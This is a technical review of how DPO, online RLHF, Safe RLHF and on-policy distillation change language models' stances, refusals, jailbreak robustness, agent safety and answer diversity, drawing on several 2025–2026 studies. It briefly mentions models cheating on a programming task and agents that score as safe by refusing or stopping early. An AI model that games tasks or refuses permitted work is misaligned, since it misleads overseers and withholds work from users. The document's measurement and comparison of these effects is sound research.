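### From "DPO left it unchanged" to a general claim

Suppose a study runs DPO, finds that behaviour X stayed the same, and concludes that the preference stage does not affect X. The conclusion needs several more premises:

1. **The pairs differed in X.** In Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings, the model's own number of headings changed greatly when the paired answers differed by one, but hardly at all when they had the same number.
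2. **Training was strong enough.** A large β, a low learning rate or a short run can leave almost every behaviour unchanged.
3. **X had room to change.** A model that already refuses nearly every harmful request cannot refuse many more.
4. **The test could detect the change.** With 500 answers from each model, the margin of error on a drop in refusals from 20% to 17% is about 5 points. A study of that size could easily miss the drop that DPO causes in the drain example.
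5. **Other methods and data would give the same result.** Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason in Spanish. Students that trained on their own answers with reverse KL mostly kept answering in English. With forward KL, or with answers written by the teacher, students switched almost completely to Spanish.

A study can check whether its pairs, training and test were adequate, but it cannot establish the last premise by running only DPO. A negative result from online training has the same problem. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) points out that GRPO can reinforce only behaviour that the model already produces consistently. If the model almost never does X, GRPO may not change how often it does X, even though DPO on other models' answers would teach it.

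### Designing a matched comparison

To compare the methods fairly, a researcher starts each one from the same model, π₀, and uses the same prompts and the same underlying judgements about which answers are better. The researcher trains each method with several values of β and saves checkpoints along the way. To estimate a checkpoint's reverse KL from π₀, the researcher samples its answers to new prompts and averages log π(y) − log π₀(y), where π is the checkpoint. The researcher can then plot X against KL and compare the methods at the same KL.

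In the drain example, online RLHF and DPO give the risky answer, A, equally often when compared at the same KL. With β = 1, RLHF raises A to 0.78 and DPO on pairs of A and B raises it to 0.68, but RLHF has also moved further, to a KL of 0.19 compared with 0.08. Raising β to 1.75 brings RLHF's KL down to 0.08, and its probabilities are then 0.68, 0.23 and 0.09. The remaining difference is in refusals, which DPO leaves at 0.17 because its pairs did not include any.

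Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training in this way. On all four of their datasets, performance rose and then fell as KL increased, and the online runs peaked higher. A single checkpoint from each method could have come from either side of its peak.

However, KL depends partly on the method. If one method tends to stay closer to the starting model and so has fewer side effects, comparing methods at equal KL hides that advantage. A study should also compare them at the settings a developer would choose.

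### Giving each method the same judgements

DPO and online RLHF can use the same data, since DPO can train directly on the preference pairs and online RLHF can fit a reward model to them. Safe RLHF also needs a safe or harmful label for each answer, so if it does better than DPO, the extra labels may be the reason.

One remedy is to give the other methods those labels too. SafeDPO already does this for DPO by swapping pairs and, according to *BSO* (2026), also adds a safety margin to the loss. For online RLHF, a developer can fit the reward model to the same corrected pairs, or train on the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost. With the second option, the comparison with Safe RLHF tests only whether adjusting that multiple during training helps.

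Distillation uses a teacher instead of preference labels, but the teacher can also label pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the teacher's implied rewards, β log(π_T(y)/π₀(y)), gives the probability that it labels one answer as better than another. With β = 1, the teacher in the drain example labels B as better than A 93% of the time, B as better than C 84% of the time, and C as better than A 71% of the time. If DPO trains on enough pairs labeled this way, its optimum is the teacher's distribution, which is also the target of distillation.

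For long answers, the log-ratios can differ so much that nearly every label favors the same answer. Training on the size of the difference avoids this. One such method, d-DPO, which Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline, fits DPO's implicit rewards to a preference model's scores by squared error. A teacher's log-ratios could replace those scores. Conversely, a developer who has only human labels can train a teacher on them with RLHF and then distill it.

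Even when the judgements come from the same source, a label comparing two whole answers carries less information than a teacher's probabilities at every token.

### RL's Razor and the distance a model moves

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied in *RL's Razor* why some training changes a model more than it needs to. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. Across dozens of runs with different settings, the GRPO models matched the SFT models on the new tasks and lost much less performance on six unrelated benchmarks.

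The best predictor of this loss was the KL divergence from the starting model on the new task, averaged over the starting model's answers. It explained 71% of the variation in the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment, where reverse KL explained 93%.

Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that many policies can solve the same task, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the starting policy. They prove that, under ideal conditions, reinforcement learning reaches the perfect-scoring policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting policy. Suppose the reward in the drain example is 1 for the safe answers, B and C, and 0 for A. Reinforcement learning would then reach a policy that gives B 60% of the time and C 40%, with a KL of 0.69. SFT on refusals alone would also produce a perfect-scoring policy, but with a KL of 1.61.

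How well a model keeps its old abilities seems to depend more on the output distribution it ends up with than on the algorithm used to train it. SFT on an RL-trained model's answers preserved old abilities as well as RL did. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimise KL preserved them better than RL did.

For DPO, the closest evidence is a test of SimPO on the chemistry task. SimPO behaved like SFT, while an on-policy method that learned only from correct answers behaved like GRPO. This suggests that sampling from the current policy, rather than learning from bad examples, keeps the model close to its starting point. But SimPO has no reference model, and in this test other models wrote both answers in each pair, so DPO on a model's own answers might change the model less.

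The proof does not carry over directly to online RLHF or Safe RLHF, because their reward models give graded scores. In the over-optimisation example, the best policy without a KL penalty would always give D, the overrated list of products, and would have a KL divergence of 6.9 from the starting model. On-policy sampling may slow the move toward D, but training still heads in that direction.

In distillation, a student that matches its teacher exactly ends up as far from its starting point as the teacher is, whichever model wrote the training answers. Piskorz and colleagues tested this with Llama and Qwen students of at most 1.5 billion parameters, separately varying the source of the answers, the direction of KL and the learning rate. At a low learning rate, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At five times that rate, it fell by 11 to 14 points,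 whether the student or the teacher had written the answers.

The learning rate alone probably doesn't explain the gap in *RL's Razor*, since Shenfeld and colleagues tried several rates for each method and compared the best trade-offs. The difference in teachers between the two studies may explain more, though neither study tests this. Piskorz and colleagues used teachers from the student's own model family, while much of the SFT data in *RL's Razor* came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, whose answers were probably further from what the student would write.

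On-policy data can still matter for safety. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used distillation to train a standard student model from a teacher of the same size that had learned safe behaviour during pretraining. The student became more robust when trained on its own answers than when trained on the teacher's. Training on the teacher's answers sometimes did worse than ordinary safety training.

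### The closest study to a four-way comparison

Three searches of arXiv, covering papers since June 2025, found no study that trained one checkpoint with all four methods. An older study, or one published elsewhere, may exist.

Several studies cover part of the comparison. Li and colleagues ran DPO, on-policy distillation and two constrained methods related to Safe RLHF, but they used 100 prompts for distillation and 40% or all of a large dataset for the other methods. Wu and colleagues compared GRPO with on-policy distillation, and *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) compared DPO with GRPO. The studies used different starting models and judges, so their results cannot be combined into one ranking.

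The closest comparison is by Wen and colleagues, who trained three image-and-text models with GRPO, an adapted Safe RLHF and on-policy distillation. They did not include DPO or compare the results at equal KL. The table gives safety win rates against each starting model on BeaverTails-V.

| Starting model | GRPO | Safe RLHF | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63.8 | 65.9 | 62.1 |
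| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.0 | 52.3 | 76.2 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 78.1 | 71.3 | 79.3 |

Each method ranks first on one of the three models, so a four-way comparison from a single checkpoint could produce a ranking that holds only for that checkpoint.

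## Measured effects on values, refusals and safety

Several studies have measured how one or two of the four methods affect a model's opinions, refusals and resistance to misuse, and their main findings seem to conflict. In one study the preference stage hardly changed the model's values, in another DPO made a model less cautious, and Google DeepMind found that training after SFT made little difference to the safety of its Gemini models.

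### Stances on contested topics

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured a model's values by the positions it takes on questions such as whether to stop immigration. They selected 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics, and had each model answer every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. *Drift* is the change in one of these probabilities, averaged over a topic, between the start and end of a training stage. In a manual check of 100 answers, people agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

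The experiments used base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters. SFT used either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3B Llama's share of neutral responses by 0.38, and the share came close to its peak within the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the supportive share by 0.15. Each model shifted toward the most common stance in its training data, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

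Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models with PPO, DPO or SimPO on UltraFeedback and on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. They describe the resulting drift as minimal or absent. The table shows their results for UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO, support | PPO, neutral | DPO, support | DPO, neutral | SimPO, support | SimPO, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
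| Immigration | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.18 | −0.17 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | −0.18 | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.27 | −0.24 |

Some of these changes are too large to call "minimal". SimPO's change of 0.27 on climate, for example, is larger than the 0.15 that SFT on Alpaca added to support for immigration. The smallest changes may be noise, since each topic had only 50 questions. All nine neutral figures are negative, so the models took sides more often after every kind of training.

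Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small drift to a low *value gap*: the chosen and rejected answers in most pairs take nearly the same stance. Geng and colleagues found a similarly small effect when both answers in a pair had the same number of bold headings.

### Pairs with opposite stances

A test of this explanation used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one condition the supportive answer was always labelled as chosen, and in the other the opposing answer was. These are the drifts on immigration for the 3B Llama after SFT on WildChat.

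| Chosen answers | Measured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Supportive | Oppose | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Opposing | Support | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Opposing | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |

The paper's main text reports a 0.46 rise in support, but the full results in its appendix show that opposition rose by 0.46 and support fell slightly.

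DPO can therefore change a model's stance a great deal when the preference pairs differ in stance. Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO amplifies positions the SFT model already leans toward and moves only partway toward positions it rarely takes. Qwen3 4B fits this description on immigration, where DPO raised support by 0.56 in one condition but opposition by only 0.16 in the other. The Llama model doesn't fit it on abortion, where it was neutral at least 86% of the time after SFT, yet DPO raised opposition by 0.90.

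The DPO loss gives every pair the same starting weight of 0.5, which contradicts their explanation that the gradient is strongest when the reference model already gives the chosen answer a high probability. A simpler explanation is that multiplying the odds by the same factor adds more percentage points to a stance that is already fairly common. If training multiplies the odds by 20, a stance the model takes 20% of the time rises to 83%, while one it takes 2% of the time rises only to 29%.

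The paper also states that a smaller β keeps DPO closer to the reference model, but the derivation implies the opposite. A larger β can move the policy further in the first few steps, but this effect should not last through three epochs of training.

### Whether PPO preserves values

Bhatia and colleagues' results for models that had SFT on Alpaca contradict their claim that PPO largely preserves the values learned in SFT because of its KL penalty. The following drifts toward the chosen stance are averages of the Llama results over all 11 topics.

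| SFT data | Chosen answers | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Supportive | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| WildChat | Opposing | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Alpaca | Supportive | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Alpaca | Opposing | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.02 |

After SFT on Alpaca, PPO moved the model toward opposition more than DPO did. On economic policy, for example, opposition rose by 0.54 with PPO and 0.31 with DPO. These figures may not describe this model, because the paper's table for Qwen3 4B after Alpaca lists the same drifts to the second decimal place. One of the two tables is probably a copying error.

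Part of the difference may be because the WildChat model was mostly neutral, so PPO had few opposing answers to reward. But a lack of suitable samples can't explain why PPO on supportive pairs raised support for climate action by only 0.05, since the same model already supported it at least 40% of the time.

A more basic problem with the comparison between algorithms is that DPO used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, twenty times the 5 × 10⁻⁷ used for PPO and SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues followed published recommendations for each method, so the results show the effects of typical settings, but they don't establish the paper's claim that SimPO's margin makes it conservative. Varying the margin made little difference to the drift, but a higher learning rate might have.

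The stance measure also fails on at least one topic. When the chosen answers opposed racism, DPO on the WildChat Llama raised measured support for racism by 0.18, slightly more than it raised opposition. Either the synthetic answers did not follow the prompt, or GPT-4o misjudged what counts as supporting racism.

### Olmo 3 becomes safer, then less safe

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) followed the 7B Olmo 3 chat model through its published checkpoints. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. A longer account, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, describes the method in detail.

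The test has 43,960 queries, each setting two of 265 values against each other without naming them. A judge model rates how far an answer favours each value, and the value with the higher rating wins. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these results gives every value a score. The scores are relative, so a value can drop in the ranking just because others have risen.

Safety-related values ranked low in the base model. SFT on chat data, which included explicit safety examples, raised values such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness". After DPO these fell again, and values such as "luxury" and "sexual freedom & pleasure" rose. The final stage of reinforcement learning changed the ranking very little. It used only automatically checkable rewards, so we can't infer from this result what online RLHF with a reward model would do.

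Most of the change during DPO was a lower tendency to refuse. For many safety-related values, the test's example of a strongly favourable answer is a refusal, so a model that refuses less automatically scores lower on all of them. The researchers wrote a second test with queries and example answers that avoid refusals. On this test, values still tended to move together along a line from safe to unsafe, but the link with refusals was weaker.

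Sun and colleagues also tried to predict the changes without training the model. For each preference pair, they took the difference between the model's internal activations on the chosen and rejected answers, and measured how closely it aligned with a direction representing each value. They report a rank correlation of 0.741 between the predicted and actual changes, though they think the method mostly detects the change in refusals.

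Two further runs in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* show how much DPO's effects depend on the preference pairs. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels in a subset of Olmo's DPO data, values linked to refusal rose, and the overall changes were larger than with the original labels. DPO therefore does not inherently make a model less cautious.

The second run used the harmlessness half of Anthropic's dataset. The model became less safe, even though the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones. The researchers note that the chosen answers were still much less safe than what the SFT model would have written itself. Geng and colleagues found that training on contrasts between weak answers can improve a stronger model's benchmark scores, but this run suggests that this approach can fail for safety.

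### Gemini with SFT alone

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), an informal research update, compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with pretrained versions that received SFT on the usual Gemini data mixture but none of the later training stages. The tests covered unsafe answers, refusals of harmless requests, choices in ethical dilemmas and cheating on a programming task. The team also used models to search for problem behaviours in answers to 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

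The SFT-only and production models scored similarly across the tests. Google DeepMind did not expect this and warns that it may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini. The update presents its results in charts, with no exact figures in the text. Reinforcement learning is the only detail it gives about the later training stages, so the finding can't be attributed to any of the four methods.

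One reader of the update asked whether "SFT" included training on the outputs of a model with special instructions in its prompt, which is a form of distillation. Another asked how much pretraining alone contributes, since the experiment has no comparison without SFT. A third suggested that Google's later safety training might be ineffective, in which case a different method could have a larger effect.

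### How the findings can all be true

The training data can explain much of the apparent conflict. The ordinary preference pairs in the study by Bhatia and colleagues rarely differed in political stance, so they provided little training signal for DPO to change the model's stance. Olmo's pairs must have differed in something related to refusal, because swapping the labels reversed the direction of the change. Gemini's later stages may have contained few examples that contrasted safe with unsafe behaviour, or several stages may have had opposite effects that cancelled out. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints could not distinguish these two explanations.

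The studies also measured different things. *Value Drifts* counts a refusal to take a position as neutral, and 62% of a sample of WildChat's neutral examples were refusals. The fall of 0.10 to 0.13 in neutral answers after DPO on UltraFeedback may therefore be partly a drop in refusals, which Sun and colleagues also found in Olmo. This is a guess, because nobody has separated the refusals from the balanced answers in those runs. Olmo's value scores are also relative, so a large change in the ranking could correspond to a small change in how often the model gives unsafe answers. The Gemini tests measured something closer to that frequency.

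SFT can also pass on the effects of another model's preference training. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5 chat models that had gone through RLHF, and the Llama and Qwen models learned from those models' refusals as ordinary SFT examples. In a strict before-and-after comparison, the resulting change counts as an effect of SFT, but the Llama and Qwen models might not have learned the same values if no model had ever gone through preference training.

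### Adding safety data only at the preference stage

The preference stage can have a large effect when SFT has left safety out. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) gave LLaMA-7B ordinary SFT without safety data, then trained it on a mixture of general and safety preferences. They compared PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable, so it does not need pairs. ORPO uses no reference model and trains on the SFT loss plus a term that contrasts the chosen and rejected answers.

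The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered instead of refusing. The training data included preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the three test sets. The other two were new to the models. "Best of 16" means the SFT model wrote 16 answers and PPO's reward model picked one.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
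| Best of 16 | 8.0 | 45.3 | 73.9 |
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |

DPO and PPO both taught the model to refuse most harmful requests, including those in the new test sets. None of the four trained models refused more than about 5% of harmless requests, but these were ordinary instructions, not harmless questions with alarming words. PPO did far better than using the same reward model to pick the best of 16 answers. Training can make refusals more common with each update, while picking the best answer depends on how often the SFT model already refuses.

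The other measures produce a different ranking. A judge model, Llama-3.1-70B, compared each answer with a reference answer. When the models moved from familiar instructions to those in AlpacaEval, the share of answers judged at least as factually accurate as the reference fell by 10 points for DPO and 19 points for PPO. DPO wrote longer answers. Its refusals of harmful requests often offered useful alternatives, but its ordinary replies included unnecessary material. PPO had the best balance of brevity and useful alternatives. The judge agreed with people on 98.4% of harmful-request decisions but only 63.2% of decisions about conciseness, so the results on length are much less certain.

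Janiak and colleagues set PPO's learning rate to ten times DPO's, whereas in *Value Drifts* it was one-twentieth of DPO's. This may be one reason PPO appears much stronger in their study than in *Value Drifts*. They also tuned PPO's KL penalty to keep the divergence below 6, because false refusals rose steeply above that level.

A current model would probably change less than LLaMA-7B did, because SFT data now usually include refusals. The experiment used only one model size in each of two families, LLaMA and Qwen2.

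### Six objectives on mostly harmless data

Further training can also weaken a model's existing safety, even when the new data are harmless. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, tested whether the choice of training objective affects this. They trained instruction-tuned models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics, engineering, law or cybersecurity, then tried five kinds of jailbreak prompt on them.

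Besides SFT, DPO and ORPO, they tested three variants of SFT: SFT with a KL penalty, conditional fine-tuning and inoculation prompting. Conditional fine-tuning puts a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each training prompt. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model associates that behaviour with the request.

According to the paper, the training objectives differ little after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens but sharply at larger scales, where SFT and DPO become the most vulnerable and ORPO stays the safest. The average attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only weakly support this ranking.

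| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

The margins of error are between 1.0 and 1.9 points, so the differences outside mathematics could easily be chance. In mathematics, ORPO has the lowest rate, but the KL penalty, which the paper says limits vulnerability, has the highest, and inoculation prompting also does worse than SFT. These averages cover all training lengths, but the gap between ORPO and inoculation prompting was also small in the longest runs, with rates of 8.7% and 9.3% after 800,000 tokens. ORPO's mathematics score in those runs was 60.0%, compared with 73.5% for inoculation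 prompting, so ORPO may have stayed slightly safer partly because it learned less.

Results for personality were clearer. Vennemeyer and colleagues asked the models questions that test for Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic traits. SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting increased the share of answers that matched these traits after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of mathematics training, while ORPO and the KL penalty did not. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed mostly stable.

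The DPO result is hard to generalize because the paper's loss formula omits the reference model. If the code also omits it, the loss did not measure how far the policy moved from the reference model, so the tested model was not trained with standard DPO. The data also differed between objectives, since DPO and ORPO used unsafe answers as rejected examples and plain SFT did not. Even the longest runs were short compared with training on tens of thousands of preference pairs, which usually contain many millions of tokens.

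ORPO ranks best for safety here and worst among the trained methods in the study by Janiak and colleagues. In one experiment LLaMA-7B had to learn to refuse, while in the other Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already refused and had to keep doing so. A method that changes a model slowly would do badly in the first case and well in the second.

### Safety training for agents

Refusing is often the wrong response for an agent, a model that takes actions with software tools. In an example from *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026), a user asked for an increase in a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying by how much. One model guessed 1,500 mg and changed the record. After safety training, the same model asked which dose the user wanted.

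The study used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 such tasks with simulated tools. Plaut collected 3,888 attempts by 27 models, scored them separately for safety and helpfulness on scales from 0 to 3, and paired attempts whose scores differed by at least 2 points. He ran DPO on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, first on safety pairs and then on helpfulness pairs. To check that the models had not just learned one judge's quirks, he never used the same judge to label a model's training data and to score the trained model.

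Let S be a model's safety score. The share of the safety gain that survives the second stage is

persistence = (S after safety then helpfulness training − S after helpfulness training alone) / (S after safety training alone − S after helpfulness training alone).

On average across the four models, 84% of the safety gain survived later helpfulness training, both with β = 0.05 and with β = 0.1. Individual results ranged from 64% to 105%. A value above 100% means that safety rose slightly in the second stage. In the reverse order, only 11% of the helpfulness gain survived later safety training with β = 0.05, and 4% with β = 0.1. The smaller β had slightly larger effects overall, as the DPO derivation implies.

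The safety gains may have persisted so well partly because the helpfulness pairs contained little information about safety. Safety and helpfulness scores had almost no correlation across the collected attempts (R² = 0.01), so DPO on those pairs provided little direct training against safety. The low correlation can't explain why safety training erased nearly all the helpfulness gains, because it applied there too. A very cautious model can score well on safety by stopping early or refusing, which makes it less helpful. Plaut also cannot rule out that his helpfulness training was weak.

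Across all the training runs, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness (R² = 0.77). Training on both scores together showed the same trade-off, even though the data included attempts that scored well on both. This combined training had far fewer usable pairs, which may be why it did no better. The study covers one benchmark and only DPO with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

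### The methods these studies leave out

None of the experiments in this section tested Safe RLHF, and none tested on-policy distillation as a separate stage. Only two used online RLHF, both with PPO and a fixed reward model.

| Study | DPO | Online RLHF | Safe RLHF | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | No, only RL on checked answers | No | No |
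| Google DeepMind | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Janiak and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Yes, possibly without a reference model | No | No | No |
| Plaut | Yes | No | No | No |

The Beaver experiments measured harmful answers under Safe RLHF, and the safety-distillation studies measured them under on-policy distillation, but neither measured stances on contested topics. The explanation based on a low value gap between paired responses doesn't apply to distillation, which uses no pairs. A student model that answers ordinary questions about immigration during training would learn the teacher's stance even if nobody had chosen the data for that purpose.

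Either of Safe RLHF's two scores could change a model's stance. The reward model might score answers on one side higher, or the cost model might score strong opinions as harmful and push the policy toward neutral answers. A test would need to report refusals separately from balanced answers, because *Value Drifts* counts both as neutral.

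## Measured effects on the variety of answers

*Output diversity* is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. The stance results in *Value Drifts* are averages, so they do not measure it. A model that supports a policy half the time might mix two opposite answers or always write one of two fixed paragraphs. Output diversity matters for fiction, for questions on which people disagree, and for methods that sample many answers and keep the best.

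### Wording, meaning and stance

In the drain example, two versions of B that give the same advice differ only in wording. A and B differ in meaning because only B includes precautions. C differs from both in stance because it declines to help.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured variety in wording and in meaning separately. For wording, they counted distinct word sequences, correcting for length. For meaning, they used a second model to turn each answer into a vector, then averaged the cosine distance between all pairs. An average distance of 0 means that all the vectors point in the same direction.

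The third measure comes closest to measuring stance. A classifier judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another, and a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications. The measure cannot distinguish a real range of views from factual inconsistency, since either could produce a high score.

A model's answers can become more varied in wording while becoming more similar in meaning. On story prompts, the Olmo 3 reasoning model's wording diversity score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final one, while its meaning diversity score fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

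The fourth measure, the Vendi Score, estimates how many different answers a set contains. If any two answers are either identical or completely dissimilar, it equals the exponential of the entropy,

effective number = exp( −Σ π(y) log π(y) ).

This is 1 for a model that always gives the same answer and 3 for one that gives three answers equally often.

### What each objective implies in the drain example

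The table applies this formula to the policies from earlier sections, with β = 1 where β applies. The last column leaves out A, the harmful answer, and rescales the probabilities of B and C to sum to one.

| Policy | A | B | C | Effective number | Safe answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Online RLHF optimum | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
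| Safe RLHF with a limit of zero | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Distillation from the teacher that prefers B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| DPO on pairs of A and B | 4.5 times B | – | any | 1.0 to 2.6 | 1.0 to 2.0 |

Safe RLHF's answers appear much more varied than online RLHF's only because it still gives the harmful answer half the time. Among the safe answers, B and C, the two policies are equally narrow, because B and C have the same cost and the penalty on harm therefore does not change the ratio between them.

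The DPO row gives a range because those pairs don't determine how often the model refuses. The effective number is 2.3 if each answer has its own independent score, and about 1.5 for the policy that refuses 90% of the time.

These figures depend on the rewards, β and the teacher, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The RLHF optimum has an effective number of 2.6 with β = 5 and 1.4 with β = 0.5. Online RLHF can also increase variety. If A, B and C had rewards of 0, 0.51 and 0.92, the optimum with β = 1 would give each answer a third of the time, for an effective number of 3.0. Distillation from a teacher that used all three equally would give the same result.

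### Olmo 3: the same stages with different data

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, 2023) provided the early evidence that RLHF makes real models' answers less varied. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary of the paper, RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and between answers to different prompts.

Karouzos and colleagues studied how much such losses depend on the training data. They tested 13 published checkpoints of the 7B Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. The Think (reasoning) and Instruct (chat) models both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

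| Model | SFT | DPO | RL | Remaining at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

DPO hardly affects variety in the Think model but removes almost a quarter of it in the Instruct model, so the conclusion of a study that tested only one of them would depend on which it chose.

Think's SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's SFT started from the SFT-trained Think model and added about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. This second round restored a median of 40% of the variety that the first had removed, so SFT can also make a model's answers more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT moved a model's variety toward that of the training data, whether that meant raising or lowering it,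 and had no built-in tendency to reduce it.

The difference between the two DPO stages is harder to explain. Think had less variety left to lose, which may be part of the reason. It cannot be the whole reason, because DPO removed about a tenth of the remaining variety in Think and more than a third in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that in a model with little variety, both answers in a pair are close to what the model already writes, which makes the DPO gradient small. This explanation does not fit well with Think's training. Its DPO data followed the Delta Learning recipe, so other models wrote both answers, and every pair has the same DPO weight when training starts.

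The two DPO datasets also differed. The one for Instruct included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Separating the effect of the data from that of the starting model would require training both checkpoints on both datasets.

The RL stage used checkable rewards, here without a KL penalty, so, as in the study of Olmo's values, it is not evidence about online RLHF. Its effects varied by task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it lowered Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's, even though DPO had just increased variety on the same task.

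Six further checkpoints were trained with this kind of RL directly from the base model, and kept 93% of its variety on average. But their accuracy on GSM8K was only between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Training that barely changes a model's accuracy can easily leave its variety intact, so this comparison does not show that RL reduces variety less than SFT for the same improvement.

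### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

A model that stops making mistakes will usually give less varied answers, which few users would mind. To separate this effect from a real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all answers and then among only the correct ones, on six tasks with checkable answers. If variety fell as much among the correct answers as among all answers, the whole loss was real narrowing.

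| Task | Share of the loss that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise formatting instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three benchmarks) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Function writing (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The low figures for code may be partly due to the measure, which compares programs as text. When Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs, the trained models' solutions looked much more uniform than the base model's.

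Narrowing among correct answers makes voting less useful. Developers sometimes sample many solutions and take the most common final answer, which helps only if the errors differ from one sample to the next. Voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, but Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to gain. Two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems make a fairer comparison. The one whose correct answers were twice as varied gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. On TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's accuracy because the most common answer was often the misconception.

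No such filter exists for stories or contested questions. On story prompts, the effective number of answers fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although a judge model preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. On PRISM, the source of the stance questions in *Value Drifts*, both final models' answers lost 78% of their variety in meaning. On the measure closest to stance, Think's answers still contradicted each other more than they agreed, while Instruct's did not. Neither measure identifies which views disappeared.

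### Whether variety can return after training

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers cannot restore the lost variety when the model is in use. They base this on a test in which they stopped Think from writing out its reasoning before answering. They report that this recovered no variety on any task, but their full results include clear exceptions in summarisation.

| Summarisation task | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning |
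|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
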